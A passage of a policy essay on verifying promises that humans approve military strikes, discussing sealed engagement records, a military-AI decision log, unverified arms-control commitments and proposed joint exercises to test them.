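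The boxes also help only with weapons that carry them, and an army could keep some unregistered weapons for use in a crisis. Gubrud and Altmann replied that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This argument is more convincing for swarms built to attack warships than for a cheap drone whose maker adds a recognition program.

Jamming is another problem, because a weapon that loses its link to the console cannot receive the code. Its box would look the same whether the enemy had jammed the signal or nobody had given an order. The codes also reveal slightly more than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. Each hash comes with a time, so a thief who stole what they call "strings of gibberish" could still learn how often an army fires and when.

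Their standard for human judgment is much stricter than the boxes could confirm. A commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". This requirement would rule out most of the targeting software now in use. A sealed record could show that a commander had used such software, but not how much the commander relied on it. After the strike on the school in Minab, the record would probably have shown that a person approved an attack on a listed military site.

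*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) suggests how an army might record the earlier stages too. It describes a system in which commercial AI models only make recommendations, while state-owned software controls what happens next. No recommendation could lead to an attack until an authorized person approved it. A log would store which model and version the army used, what staff asked it, which rules it triggered, where people intervened and what happened afterwards.

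Wei and Shu designed the log in response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, to keep governments from depending on their suppliers. They did not intend it for foreign inspectors and have not tested it. Still, an army could seal such a log in the same way as an engagement record, which would extend the checks from authorization back to targeting. But the log would contain far more secrets than a few seconds of video, so the army would be more reluctant to open it.

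### Promises that nobody checks

Some supporters of arms control think a promise can be worth having without any verification. A government that makes one may write it into doctrine, train officers to follow it and buy weapons that fit it. Breaking it then means changing manuals and habits, and risks a scandal if someone reveals the breach. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to punish violations and to require soldiers to report them and refuse to take part.

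They also pointed to rules that states regularly respect without any compliance measures, including the bans on bullets that expand in the body, on fragments invisible to X-rays and on blinding lasers. These examples are encouraging, but armies had no great need for such weapons, and a surgeon can recognise the wounds they cause. A missing approval leaves no such evidence. States could also break the ban on biological weapons out of sight, and the Soviet Union secretly did.

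The nuclear promises provide some evidence about doctrine. The American commitment to a human in the loop survived a change of president, and Congress wrote a version of it into law. The 2022 paper also repeated a promise not to target any other state's territory, 28 years after the first detargeting agreement. But wording can also be dropped. Kimball recounts that the American draft of a 2023 political declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but that the published version does not.

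None of this shows that a promise changed what an army would otherwise have done. The best evidence that a promise can do so is the American decision to aim the Minuteman missiles at the ocean, which followed directly from the agreement and made an accident less dangerous. The agreement worked without verification because the United States also benefited from it. An army benefits less from a promise to approve each strike, though such a promise may prevent mistakes the army would regret.

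Concern for reputation deters a government from breaking a promise only if people are likely to learn about the violation. Unverified promises therefore constrain governments more when their violations are likely to leak. Israeli intelligence officers described their review of targets to journalists, and American soldiers can complain to Congress. A government that expects its own violations to leak and its rival's to stay secret has good reason to ask for something stronger than a promise.

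### Testing the seals and the promises

Two friendly armies could test sealed records in a joint exercise. Each army would fit glass boxes to a few dozen drones and their consoles, then run several hundred simulated strikes. In a randomly chosen share of the strikes, a team would try to cheat by letting the drone attack on its own, staging the video or blaming a lost link on jamming. Inspectors from the other army would see only the codes and a sample of records. The organisers would count how many violations the inspectors found and how often the inspectors accused an honest crew.

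Intelligence officers from the inspecting army would then use the same records to try to work out the range of the drones' cameras, the features their software recognises and the army's usual tactics. If the inspectors caught most of the cheating while the intelligence officers learned little, the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe would be manageable at the authorization stage. Rivals would be unlikely to accept the system if every sample large enough to expose cheating also revealed what the cameras can do, since even allies would have reason to hesitate.

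Researchers could test unverified promises by tracking what governments do after making them. The understanding that Bessent described is a convenient case because it is recent and vague. Within two or three years, either government could define a "major military operation", add the rule to its manuals, practise it in exercises and require it in contracts for new weapons. Researchers would also need to look for these changes in comparable countries that made no such promise, because armies may adopt human approval for other reasons. If the changes appeared only in the United States and China, the promise would probably have had an effect, but if they appeared everywhere or nowhere, it would be hard to attribute any effect to the promise.
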